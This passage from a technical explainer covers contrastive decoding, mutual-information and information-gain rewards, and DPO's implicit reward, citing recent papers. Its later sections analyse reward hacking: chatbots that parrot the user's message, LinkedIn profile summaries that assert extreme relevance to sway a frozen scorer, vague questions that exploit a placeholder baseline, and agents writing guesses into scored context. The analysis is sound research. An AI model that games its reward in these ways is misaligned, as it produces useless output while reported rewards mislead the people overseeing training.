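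With the constraint in place, searching harder for high-scoring text helped. Beam search reached a MAUVE of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for sampling from the same scores. Human judges preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling, a standard method that discards unlikely tokens, choosing it 2.6 times as often for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. On stories written by GPT-2 XL, however, they chose nucleus sampling more often for fluency.

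The method depends on the amateur model having the right weaknesses. Using the same model as both expert and amateur gave highly repetitive text, and using a trigram model as the amateur, which predicts each word from only the previous two, reduced MAUVE to 0.73. For summarization, subtracting a small but competent summarizer did worse than plain beam search, because the summaries it rated most likely were already good.

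### The constraint applied to the three replies

In the three-reply example, the dull reply had a probability of 0.10 after the message, the specific reply 0.02 and the garbled reply 10⁻⁷. If the constraint applies to whole replies with α = 0.1, and the dull reply is the most likely one, the cutoff is 0.01. The dull and specific replies pass, and the garbled one falls below the cutoff by a factor of 100,000. The specific reply then wins at any μ above 0.29, including μ = 1, where the garbled reply won without the constraint.

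The threshold needs little tuning in this example, because any α between about one in a million and 0.2 keeps the specific reply and excludes the garbled one. Above 0.2, only the dull reply remains. The constraint also excludes the large group of garbled replies that made up about 82% of the policy's output at a KL coefficient of β = 1. With the whole group excluded, the specific reply makes up 91% of the output and the dull one 9%.

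Real decoders apply the rule to each token separately, which weakens it. Each token can be up to ten times less likely than the most likely alternative. Five tokens with a probability of 0.04 each make a reply with a probability of about 10⁻⁷, the same as the garbled one. All five pass if no other token at those steps has a probability above 0.4. The constraint therefore stops a single absurd token like "NetMessage" much more reliably than a run of slightly odd ones.

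The cutoff can also bring back the dull reply. If the first word of the specific reply has a probability of 0.02 and "I" has a probability of 0.5, the cutoff is 0.05, which removes the specific reply before the log ratio scores it.

### Subtracting only when the model is uncertain

Another way to limit the damage is to subtract at fewer tokens. van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, wanted summaries free of hallucinations, meaning claims that the source document doesn't support. They suspected that a summarizer falls back on common phrases when it is unsure what comes next. Their measure of uncertainty was entropy:

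H = −Σ_w p(w | x, earlier tokens) log p(w | x, earlier tokens)

Entropy is low when one token dominates and high when many are about equally likely. In one of their two summarizers, it averaged 3.1 at the first token of a hallucination and 2.4 at supported tokens. They therefore subtract μ log p(y_t | earlier tokens) only where entropy exceeds a threshold τ of about 3.6, and use ordinary likelihood elsewhere.

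Subtracting the language model at every token lowered ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human summary, by 3.13%, compared with 0.98% when subtracting only when triggered. The best weights were 0.13 for one summarizer and 0.66 for the other.

The evidence that hallucinations fell is weaker. One automatic factuality measure rose slightly for both summarizers, from 0.155 to 0.167 and from 0.126 to 0.128, but another fell for both. Van der Poel and colleagues trust the first more because its classifier was trained on the same kind of news summaries. They ran no human evaluation. They also rescored 500 annotated summaries and found that the score of a hallucination's first token dropped more than the scores of supported tokens, as intended. But they had tuned μ and τ on the same 500 summaries, partly to produce that effect.

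In their example, the article is about a drunk driver who killed a motorcyclist. Subtraction made both summarizers' output more specific. The stronger one correctly replaced "a man" with "a drink-driver", but the weaker one wrote that the crash "killed a couple", which is false. *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) keeps the subtraction but conditions the subtracted probability on the document's domain.

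*Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) again uses an uncertainty trigger, this time for mathematical reasoning. It intervenes only where a model's confidence is low compared with its confidence on recent tokens. For the denominator, the method runs the same model on a copy of its own reasoning in which placeholders replace the tokens it was most confident about. On competition problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters by roughly 3–5%. It performed about as well as MTI, which *LoopCD* (2026) describes as intervening at high-entropy tokens with a negative prompt.

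Correct answers are a better test than automatic factuality scores, but they don't show that the content of the subtracted predictions matters. The damaged copy is designed to give flatter predictions. Subtracting completely flat predictions would be the same as sampling at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and some of the gain may come from this effect.

### Amplifying a context

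Context-aware decoding, from Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, makes a model rely more on a document in its prompt. Given a text saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, the language model LLaMA still answered that it had won two, in line with older training data. Shi and colleagues compute the next-token probabilities with and without the document c and sample from a distribution proportional to

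p(y_t | c, x, earlier tokens)^(1+s) / p(y_t | x, earlier tokens)^s

where s sets the strength. Dividing the exponents by 1 + s gives a subtraction weight of μ = s / (1 + s). They used s = 0.5 for summaries and s = 1 for questions whose document contradicts the model's memory, so μ was one third or one half. The formula has no plausibility constraint.

The subtraction worked best where the document conflicts with the model's memory. One test replaces the correct answer in a document with a different name and checks whether the model follows the document. LLaMA-30B's score on this test rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. Both figures come from greedy decoding, so less random sampling can't explain the gain. The same model's ROUGE-L on news summaries rose from 25.8 to 31.8. The instruction-tuned FLAN models, which had already seen the ordinary version of the questions in training, got slightly worse on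 that version.

The same formula also makes models follow instructions more closely. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) adapted it from image generation in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, and 75% of human judgments favoured an assistant that used it. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds the plausibility constraint and justifies it from the backward form of PMI. A token may be strong evidence that a certain prompt came before it, even if the model would almost never write that token after that prompt.

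Higher strengths give some idea of how over-subtraction affects text before it breaks down. In *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the context is a fact about the user, and s goes up to 3, or μ = 0.75. Given the context that the user is a toddler, Llama 2 explains Newton's second law with giggling, bouncing and "WOWZA!" Given that the user likes comedies, it describes the bleak science-fiction film *Blade Runner 2049* as having humorous exchanges between its androids. Fifteen participants rated replies as more personalized when s was higher, but personalization is the quality that the score amplifies, and nothing in the study indicates that they checked the film descriptions for accuracy.

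A fixed strength is also wrong for many tokens. *CoCoA* (2025) notes that it over-corrects when the document and the model agree, and under-corrects when the conflict is subtle. An earlier method, AdaCAD, sets the strength at each step by how far the two distributions differ, but a large difference doesn't show whether the document or the model is right.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, treat that as the main problem. They show that the sampling distribution in these methods is the one that minimizes

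KL(q ‖ with context) − μ KL(q ‖ without context)

The first term keeps the output close to the model that has read the document, and the second pushes it away from the model that hasn't. As μ approaches 1, the push grows without limit. If the document contains an error, subtraction amplifies the error along with everything else.

To measure this, Jiang and colleagues found questions that each model could answer from memory and gave it documents with wrong answers. Existing methods kept the correct answer less than 6% of the time. Their replacement compares the model's top probability with and without the document. It subtracts only when the document makes the model more confident, and otherwise blends the two distributions. This raised the figure, but only to between 16% and 33%. Performance did not drop when the document was right.

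### What recent tests found

The strongest criticism of contrastive decoding concerns vision-language models, which sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture. Visual contrastive decoding runs the same model on a noisy copy of the image and subtracts the resulting predictions from those for the original, on the theory that the noisy copy produces mostly hallucinations.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) found that the noisy copy mostly made the model answer "No" to questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Subtracting the model's predictions for that copy therefore pushed answers towards "Yes". This raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on a set of questions where the model had been saying "No" too often, but lowered it from 80.9% to 78.0% on a set where it already said "Yes" too often. Telling the model to answer "Yes" if possible gave similar gains.

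They also traced much of the apparent benefit to the plausibility constraint. In one of their examples, the model gives the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so plain sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. With α = 0.1, the constraint removes "Yes" because its probability is below the 9.12% cutoff. The model then always answers correctly, whatever the subtracted term is.

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the test to full captions of 500 photographs. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the photograph. Self-introspective decoding, one of the methods listed, subtracts predictions based on the least informative parts of the image.

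| Decoding method (α = 0.1 where used) | LLaVA-v1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Plausibility constraint, no subtraction | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding beat every contrastive method on every model. On two of the three models, adding a subtraction to the constraint made the captions worse. On LLaVA, Bendre and colleagues then replaced the subtraction with random noise of similar size. Hallucinations fell from 57.2% to 51.4% for visual contrastive decoding and stayed about the same for the self-introspective method.

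These results don't carry over directly to open-ended writing. Greedy decoding captions photographs well, so a constraint that pushes sampling towards it helps there. In the 2022 experiments, greedy decoding gave the most repetitive text of any method and scored a MAUVE of 0.14 on news generated by GPT-2 XL. Contrastive decoding scored 0.94, so something besides the constraint must account for its result. Samplers that discard unlikely tokens and subtract nothing are the more relevant comparison. The best of these reached 0.91, so the subtraction's advantage in MAUVE was modest, though it was larger for coherence.

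Other recent work replaces the separate amateur model. *LightReasoner* (2025) notes that contrastive decoding must run two models for every token and needs a large gap in ability between them, and moves the contrast into training. *LoopCD* works with models that pass their input through the same layers several times, and takes the amateur's predictions from one of those passes.

### Predictions for trained policies

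Context-aware decoding is closely related to training with a KL penalty. Its sampling formula multiplies the ordinary probability by the exponential of s times the PMI. The optimal policy for a PMI reward has the same form with 1/β in place of s, except that it normalizes over whole texts, whereas the decoder normalizes at every token. Decoding with s = 1 therefore gives a rough idea of how a policy trained with β = 1 would behave. The table converts the weights in this section using μ = 1 / (1 + β).

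| Method | μ | Matching β | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered PMI for summaries | 0.13 or 0.66 | 6.6 or 0.5 | Subtracts only at uncertain tokens |
| Context-aware decoding | 0.33 or 0.5 | 2 or 1 | None in the score |
| Context Steering, strongest setting | 0.75 | 0.33 | None in the score |
| Contrastive decoding | 1 | 0 | Plausibility constraint |

When the subtraction is weak, the policy's replies will probably stay dull. A large β keeps the policy near a reference model that already favours stock phrases. Even a small β may not change this, because a policy-gradient trainer can only reinforce text that the policy samples. The subtitle reranker had the same limitation, because its candidates were so dull that a better score made little difference.

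Strong subtraction should push a policy towards odd tokens, but probably not the ones a decoder finds. Contrastive decoding scores the whole vocabulary at every step, so it finds "NetMessage" immediately. A policy that gives "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ would need about 300 million samples at that position to produce it once. The first odd tokens to become more common should be ones the starting model already writes sometimes, such as the exclamations and stage directions in the toddler example. Rarer ones can follow as the policy changes.

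Long outputs should be at higher risk, partly because small oddities add up and partly because subtraction distorts length. Jiang and colleagues show that subtraction amplifies the decision to stop like any other. Suppose that at every step a model is three times as likely to continue as to stop with the context, and equally likely to do either without it. The average length with the context is four tokens. At s = 1, the odds of continuing rise to nine to one and the average length rises to ten tokens. If the context made stopping more likely instead, subtraction would shorten the output.

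The evidence for garbling late in a text is older and less certain. Li and colleagues saw it in networks that had to carry the message forward in a fixed-size memory, and suggested that attention might help by letting a model look back at the message directly. Current language models use attention. Contrastive decoding also produced coherent continuations of 256 tokens, though only with the plausibility constraint. The length distortion follows from the formula itself, so it doesn't depend on the type of network.

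## Copying and leaking when text is rewarded for predicting a known target

Most of the decoding methods above score the optimized text itself. The backward form, log p(x | y) − log p(x), scores only how well the optimized text y predicts a fixed target x, and the most direct way to make x predictable is to copy it into y.

### Why a copy scores highest

If y quotes x in full, and the scoring model can recognize a quotation, then p(x | y) is close to 1 and the backward score is close to its maximum of −log p(x). This high score is accurate, because y does contain x. Better probability estimates would therefore remove some garbled replies but not copies.

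If a message has 12 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20, the maximum reward is 35.9 nats. A good, specific reply that makes the message a million times more likely scores 13.8, while a reply that quotes the message scores nearly 35.9.

Repeating the message without quotation marks scores somewhat less. In ordinary conversation, each reply is also the message that the next speaker answers, so a given sentence is about equally common in both roles. Bayes' theorem then gives

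p(the message was x | the reply is x) = p(the reply is x | the message was x)

If people repeat a message one time in 1,000, the repetition's score drops by 6.9 to 29.0, which is still more than twice the specific reply's score.

Averaging pointwise mutual information over messages and replies limits the influence of rare pairs, but it doesn't prevent copying either. The average is the mutual information, H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about the message and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reply. A policy that always quotes the message leaves no uncertainty, so it reaches the maximum, H(X). Writing the message backwards would work equally well if the scoring model could recover the message from it.

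Adding a reward for fluency may not be enough to prevent copying, because people do sometimes repeat each other and the repeated sentence is usually grammatical. Suppose the specific reply has a probability of 0.02 after the message and the repetition has 0.001. The repetition then gets the higher weighted score from the first section, (1 − μ) log p(y | x) + μ log p(x | y), at any μ above 0.16. By the earlier conversion, that corresponds to a KL coefficient β below about 5.

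### Chatbots trained on the backward score

The 2015 chatbot researchers used the backward score only for reranking. A year later, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, trained a chatbot on a mutual-information reward. They started from a network trained on about 80 million pairs of film subtitles, then used policy gradients to raise

(1/N_y) log p(y | previous turns) + (1/N_x) log p(x | y)

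where N_y and N_x are the lengths of the reply and the message. The first term rewards ordinary fluency and the second is the backward likelihood. Early in this stage they applied the reward only to the end of each reply and trained the beginning by ordinary likelihood, gradually shortening that part to nothing.

In the final stage, two chatbots talked to each other for up to five turns, and the mutual-information reward had half the total weight. Another quarter rewarded replies that made eight stock phrases, such as "I have no idea", unlikely as the next turn. The last quarter rewarded turns that differed from the same speaker's previous turn. This last reward gives some protection against copying, because if both chatbots only repeated each other, each would soon be repeating itself. But it wouldn't penalize a chatbot for repeating the other's message once.

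A copied reply can look natural. In a conversation that Li, Monroe and colleagues published from the older reranking system, one chatbot wrote "See you later", the other answered "See you later", and the exchange continued in the same way. People often answer that phrase by repeating it, so the repetition scores well on fluency and on predicting the message.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) dropped the fluency term in *DIALOGPT*. They trained a version of the language model GPT-2 on 147 million Reddit exchanges, then tried to improve it by policy-gradient training on p(x | y) alone. The reward rose steadily on held-out messages, but training easily produced what they call a parroting model, which repeated the message.

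Reranking with the same score gave useful replies. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 replies to each message and kept the one from which a backward model could best predict the message. The table compares this method with greedy decoding from the same 345-million-parameter model. BLEU-4 counts matching sequences of up to four words.

| Measure | Greedy | Reranked |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct two-word sequences | 26.3% | 45.6% |
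| BLEU-4 | 4.56% | 3.94% |
| Average length in words | 12.2 | 17.2 |

Some of the added variety probably comes from sampling, since the comparison changes both how replies are generated and how they are chosen. Human judges still rated the reranked replies highly, sometimes above human-written ones.

Training is more likely than reranking to lead to copying because it reinforces the copies it samples. If the model repeats the message one time in 1,000, only 1.6% of 16-sample lists will contain a repetition. Policy-gradient training starts by sampling from the same model, but each sampled repetition gets a very large reward, which makes repetition more likely in later rounds. If the odds doubled each round, they would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about even in ten rounds.

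Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they did not test. They suggest that transformers, the type of network they used, can become trapped in local optima because of their strong representation power. Local optima are solutions that small changes can't improve, although better ones exist elsewhere. But they also say that parroting maximizes mutual information, which would make it a global optimum. The network's power may still have mattered by helping it find that optimum, since a policy has to be able to copy a sentence before training can reinforce copying.

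Other differences from the 2016 experiment could also explain the result:

- The reward had no fluency term and no reward for avoiding repetition.
- As written, the reward was the probability p(x | y), not its logarithm. In the 12-token example, this makes a repetition worth about four million times as much as the specific reply, so the specific reply gets almost no reward.
- The filters that Zhang and colleagues list for their Reddit data don't remove replies that repeat the message, so the original model may have learned to do this occasionally.

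The two experiments also used different networks and data, and no test isolates any of these causes. Zhang and colleagues left training with a regularizer to future work.

### Thoughts that predict the next word

A copying policy needs to see its target. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a model for writing a thought that predicts text it hasn't seen. They take a document, hide everything after a randomly chosen point, and have the model write a thought about what comes next. The reward for a thought c is

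r(c) = log p_θ(x_t | earlier text, c) − log p̄_φ(x_t | earlier text)

where x_t is the true next token, p_θ is the current model and p̄_φ is a baseline model that gets no thought. This is an information-gain reward, and it needs no human grader or answer key, so any document can serve as training data.

A thought may name the next token, but only as a guess. Averaged over the tokens that could really come next, its reward can't exceed

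KL( true distribution of the next token ‖ baseline's distribution )

which is the amount by which the baseline's predictions fall short of perfect ones. Suppose a document reports a fair coin toss and the baseline gives heads and tails 50% each. A thought that raises heads to 90% gains 0.59 if the coin lands heads and loses 1.61 if it lands tails, for an average loss of 0.51. If the model could see the result before writing the thought, it could gain up to 0.69 every time. Repeated passes over the same documents would weaken this protection, because the model could memorize what comes next.

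Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base in this way on a billion tokens, which raised its average score on a set of math and science benchmarks from 30.3 to 36.0. Continued ordinary pretraining on the same tokens raised it to 30.9. (The math part of these averages divides the total of five benchmarks by six. Dividing by five changes the overall averages to about 31.9, 38.1 and 32.9, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) Most of the advantage over continued pretraining came from science, where the new method scored 39.7 and continued pretraining scored 32.0, below the original model's 34.5.

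Writing 16 thoughts for each document takes much more computation than ordinary pretraining on it. In a separate comparison that accounted for the extra computation, the method averaged 43.4 after training on 170 million tokens, while ordinary pretraining reached 38.0 after 6 billion.

The reward depends only on whether a thought helps the model's own predictions, so thoughts don't have to be readable. Hatamizadeh and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen thoughts and found them grammatical and relevant. In the example they print, a news story about an ornament competition stops at "The four winning classes will". The thought predicts that a detail such as what the classes receive will come next, but it doesn't name a specific word.

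### The lagged baseline

An information-gain reward can also rise because its denominator, the probability of the token without a thought, falls. Suppose a model gives the next token a probability of 0.5 with a thought and 0.4 without one, so the reward is ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.22. If training damages the model's predictions without thoughts and the 0.4 falls to 0.1, the reward rises to 1.61, even though the thought is no more useful than before.

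Hatamizadeh and colleagues use a lagged average of the model as the baseline. After each training step they update its parameters by

φ ← 0.999 φ + 0.001 θ

where θ stands for the current model's parameters. They argue that a frozen baseline would become too different from the current model, while a baseline with no lag would push the reward towards zero and invite degenerate strategies. They say the lag mitigates reward hacking.

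They also argue that the model can't raise its reward by worsening the baseline, because the model itself would have to get worse first and would immediately lose reward. But the two prompts differ, so a network could become worse at predicting without a thought while staying just as good with one, which would raise its reward.

But the published algorithm prevents this exploit from affecting training for another reason. For each document, it samples a group of G thoughts and gives each one an advantage based on how its reward compares with the group's average:

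A_i = [G / (G − 1)] × [ r(c_i) − average r ]

All the thoughts in a group have the same baseline score, so subtracting the group average cancels it. The advantage depends only on how well each thought predicts the next token compared with the other thoughts. A frozen baseline, a lagged one or none at all would give the same update.

The experiments don't support the claim about lag either. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried decay values of 0.99, 0.995, 0.999 and 0.9995. The averages were 38.8, 39.2, 39.5 and 39.2, and training was stable every time. They did not test a frozen baseline or one without lag, and no run showed any hacking that lag could have prevented. Since the baseline cancels, the small differences between runs should come from chance or from something missing from the published algorithm.

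A decay of 0.999 also keeps the baseline close to frozen in a short run. After 200 steps, the length of several of the paper's experiments, the original model still makes up 82% of the average.

A worsening baseline could still mislead people who judge training by the reported reward, which could rise even if the thoughts don't improve. It's better to track the two terms separately. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, improved from 5.83 to 4.48. This would rule out a worse baseline if they measured it without thoughts, but they credit the thoughts for the improvement.

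The cancellation works only if every candidate has the same denominator. It doesn't apply when the subtracted probability depends on an agent's earlier choices or next action, as in the next two methods.

### Agents that search for evidence

Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, uses a frozen model to score an agent that looks up evidence. The agent gets a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining several documents, and reads passages for up to three turns. The reward for turn t is

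log p_ref(answer | question, passages 1 to t) − log p_ref(answer | question, passages 1 to t − 1)

where p_ref is the model as it was before training. Training can't make this baseline worse, because the scoring model never changes. The rewards also add up neatly. Over a whole conversation, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the rise in the answer's log-probability from start to finish. Spreading the evidence over more turns therefore doesn't raise the ceiling.

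The agent can't write the answer into the scored context either, because it picks passages from a prepared list and the scoring formula includes those passages but not the agent's reasoning. Passages that contain the answer earn a high reward, but finding them is the agent's task.

After training with this reward and a reward for the final answer, the agent reached an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of 0.518, compared with 0.252 for the untrained model. When trained on the final-answer reward alone, the agent reached 0.430 at step 50, but its score then collapsed to zero as it stopped producing valid answers.

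These results are weak evidence about whether information gain is a good guide. When every answer in a group was invalid, all got the same penalty, so there was no difference in reward to learn from. Dou acknowledges that any reward that varied between answers might have prevented this. Each group had only two answers, which made ties likely, and each result comes from a single run. Exact matches with the correct answer fell from 24% to 15% in the second half of training, while F1 rose.

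Agents also earned the reward when they failed to produce a usable answer. Total information gain averaged 4.06 for correct answers, 2.97 for answers in an invalid format, and 2.10 for wrong answers in a valid format. An agent can find the right evidence and then write an unusable answer, and only the reward for the final answer penalizes this.

An earlier method, IGPO, uses the current policy as the scoring model. *A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes IGPO's reward as the change in the policy's probability of the correct answer after each turn. The scored context includes the agent's own writing as well as its search results, so the agent can state a guess in it. The agent can't see the correct answer, but it may learn phrases that raise its own probability of that answer without improving the evidence. A frozen scorer would not adapt to such phrases during training.

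IGPO rewards a turn by the increase in the answer's probability, not its log probability, so a turn can gain at most 1. This limits the reward from any exploit, but it also gives almost no reward for early progress. Raising the answer's probability from 0.1% to 1% earns 0.009, whereas the log ratio would give 2.3. Chen and colleagues keep the reward but change how training compares and combines turns. Their method raised average scores on question-answering benchmarks by about 1.7 points over earlier training methods.

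### Vague questions that draw long answers

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, train agents to ask users for missing details, such as the dates for a flight. Their reward has no answer key. The target is the agent's own next action, and the reward for a question is the average, over the tokens of that action, of

log π(next token | conversation with the user's reply) − log π(next token | conversation with a placeholder)

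The placeholder is the sentence "No information found." A question earns a high reward if the user's reply strongly affects what the agent does next.

Copying can be useful. If a customer gives an order number, the agent should use it in its next request to the database. That request would be very unlikely without the customer's reply, so the agent gets a large reward for asking for the number. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, valid tool calls depended on the preceding reply much more (0.55 on average) than repeated or invalid ones did (0.11).

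The placeholder creates a weakness, however. Kong and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the mutual information between the user's reply and the next action, but their proof uses a denominator averaged over all the replies the user might give. With a placeholder, and leaving aside the division by length, the average is

mutual information + KL( average policy over possible replies ‖ policy given the placeholder )

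The second term can be large even if the content of the reply makes no difference. Suppose an agent asks "Could you tell me more?" and then searches for flights whatever the user says, but would have asked again after reading the placeholder "No information found." The mutual information is zero, yet the question earns a reward. Rewording the placeholder or replacing it with random tokens changed the average measured effect by less than 7%, but those tests don't compare a placeholder with the average over possible replies.

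Kong and colleagues tested for this kind of hacking by comparing targeted questions, such as a request for an order number, with vague ones, such as "How can I help you today?" Their method combines information gain with a reward for completing the task. A gate gives information gain less weight when attempts at the same task have clearly different outcomes, since the task reward can then guide training. The table shows the results with and without the gate.

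| Measure | With gate | Without gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top 10% of turns by reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Vague questions among the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average reward for a vague question | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Correlation between reward and response length | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Average number of turns | 10.4 | 13.5 |

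Longer responses don't explain the whole pattern. Among questions that drew responses of similar length, targeted ones earned 0.32 more than vague ones with the gate, but 0.06 less without it.

The test shows that the exploit can occur, but not that the gate's adaptive behaviour prevents it. The gate multiplies the information-gain term by at most one half, so removing the gate may simply give that term more weight. A lower fixed weight might work just as well. Kong and colleagues found that a very high weight on information gain significantly reduced performance.

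Training on information gain alone, without the task reward, slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's average across the benchmarks, from 0.326 to 0.319. The full method raised it to 0.481.

### Summaries that tell the scorer what to answer

The clearest recent example of hacking comes from LinkedIn. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to summarize a member's profile and job-search activity. A larger, frozen model then read the summary and a job posting and predicted whether the member had applied. If the member had applied, the reward was

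log p(yes) − log p(no)

and if not, the sign was reversed. They limited the reward to between −4 and 6.

The LinkedIn reward and information gain are both log ratios, but they subtract different terms. Information gain subtracts the log-probability of the correct answer without the summary. Half the training examples were applications, so a well-calibrated model without a summary would give each answer a probability of about 50%, and the gain could not exceed about log 2, or 0.69. The LinkedIn reward subtracts the log-probability of the opposite answer, which has no lower limit, so the reward has no upper limit. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 90% to 99% adds only 0.10 to the information gain but 2.4 to the LinkedIn reward.

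The difference also changes which predictions are best. If a member has a 60% chance of applying, information gain is highest on average when the scorer predicts 60%. The LinkedIn reward averages only 0.08 for that prediction. It averages 2.0 if the scorer is so confident in "yes" that a correct prediction earns the full 6, because the limits mean a wrong one loses only 4. The average reward for such extreme confidence is positive even if the member has a 50% chance of applying.

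The summaries changed as this predicts. One described a system administrator as "highly relevant to any job description" in several fields, and added that the relevance score was "extremely high". These statements give the scorer an answer and omit details about the member that other summaries included. Arora and colleagues found log-probability rewards "particularly susceptible to reward hacking". They attribute this to the reward favouring decisive facts that increase the scorer's confidence over subtler information.

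They compared this reward with two others that also used the scorer's predictions. One gave a point for each correct yes-or-no prediction, regardless of confidence. The other rewarded the scorer for ranking several jobs in the right order. A language model then graded the summaries, and people checked its grades.

| Reward | Accuracy | Coverage of sources | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 84.7% | 80.1% | 75% |
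| Correct prediction | 89.5% | 80.7% | 94% |
| Correct ranking | 89% | 78.7% | 96% |

All three rewards rose during training, so the reward curves alone would not have revealed the problem. The comparison does not test true information gain, which might have caused less exaggeration because it gives little extra reward for confidence above 90%.

Arora and colleagues also saw two exploits that weren't limited to the log-probability reward. Without a length limit, summaries grew so quickly that the researchers stopped the run early. Some summaries ended with a ranked list of jobs the member might like, which was a guess at the target. The researchers added a penalty for summaries longer than 150 tokens and another for writing more than one paragraph, because the lists always appeared in a new paragraph. The second penalty works only if the model doesn't put its guesses in the first paragraph.

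### Where the target can enter the text

Copying is possible only when the writer knows the target and its words reach the scoring model. The table shows which methods in this section meet each condition.

| Method | Target | Does the writer see the target? | Can the writer put the target in the scored context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward reward for dialogue | The user's message | Yes | Yes, by copying it |
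| RLP | The next token | No | Only as a guess |
| CIGPO | The correct answer | No | No, it can only choose passages |
| IGPO and A²TGPO | The correct answer | No | As a guess, or through search results |
| InfoPO | The agent's next action | The agent writes it later | Yes, by announcing the action in advance |
| LinkedIn summaries | Whether the member applied | No | As a prediction or a claim of relevance |

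The summary method from the first section rewards summaries for predicting the answers to later questions, so the answers need to appear in the text. Removing everything that reveals the target would defeat the method's purpose. In reasoning tasks, however, a text that reveals the answer may be useless, because the model can score well without learning any of the steps.

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) uses information gain as a warning sign of such leaks. Its "refiner" rewrites a question to make it easier for another model to solve, and earns a reward when that model answers correctly. A rewritten question that contained the answer would also earn the reward. To discourage this, a judge model measures the perplexity of the correct answer before and after the rewriting, and the refiner gets a penalty if the perplexity falls by more than a set proportion.

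For an answer of L tokens, the two perplexities are related by

perplexity after / perplexity before = exp( −information gain / L )

The penalty therefore starts when the information gain per token is too high. Ordinary information-gain training would give those same rewrites the largest rewards.

However, the threshold doesn't distinguish a leak from a very good explanation. If rewriting a question raises the probability of a one-token answer from 5% to 50%, the answer's perplexity falls by 90%, whether the rewrite removed a confusing phrase or hinted at the answer.

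## Implicit rewards learned from preferences and outcomes

A model can learn an implicit reward from people's choices between answers or from labels that mark solutions as right or wrong. This reward is the log ratio of the probability the trained model assigns to an answer to the probability the reference model assigns to it. It can go wrong during training, while the numerator is still changing, or later, when someone uses the finished ratio as a reward to train a new policy.

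### How preferences train a ratio

A preference dataset contains prompts x, each with an answer y_w that an annotator chose and an answer y_l that the annotator rejected. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that these choices depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The older method fits a separate reward model to the choices and then trains a policy on its scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two steps.

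Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation. They start from the implicit-reward equation, r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The last term is impractical to compute, but both answers share a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. Putting the remaining log ratios into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

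A trainer can lower this loss by gradient descent on stored pairs, without sampling from the policy. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng et al., 2026) points out that the reference terms act as a margin that differs for each pair. The policy is rewarded only for favouring the chosen answer more than the reference model did.

The DPO loss has no separate term for drifting away from the reference. If every annotator prefers the same answer, a wider gap between the answers' implicit rewards always lowers the loss, whatever β is. Hu and colleagues show that the loss can move a policy away from an already ideal reference even when annotators disagree. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the first of two answers, and the reference already produces them in the matching ratio of 4 to 1. The DPO optimum multiplies these odds by 4^(1/β), giving 16 to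 1 at β = 1 and about 4 million to 1 at β = 0.1. Hu and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that no loss in a broad family including DPO can improve a policy where the reference is poor without making it worse where the reference is ideal.

### When both answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios. Both answers can therefore become less likely while the loss decreases, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. In this example, the reference model gives each answer a probability of 2%.

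| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | All other text | DPO loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 96% | 0.69 |
| Outcome A | 4% | 0.4% | 95.6% | 0.10 |
| Outcome B | 1% | 0.01% | 98.99% | 0.01 |

Outcome B has the lower loss at every β, even though training halved the model's probability of writing the chosen answer. The lost probability moved to text that no annotator compared. The loss is the same whether that text consists of good paraphrases of the chosen answer or complete nonsense.

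Preferences over every possible pair of answers would remove this freedom, because the differences and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 would together determine the whole distribution. But real datasets usually compare only two answers per prompt.

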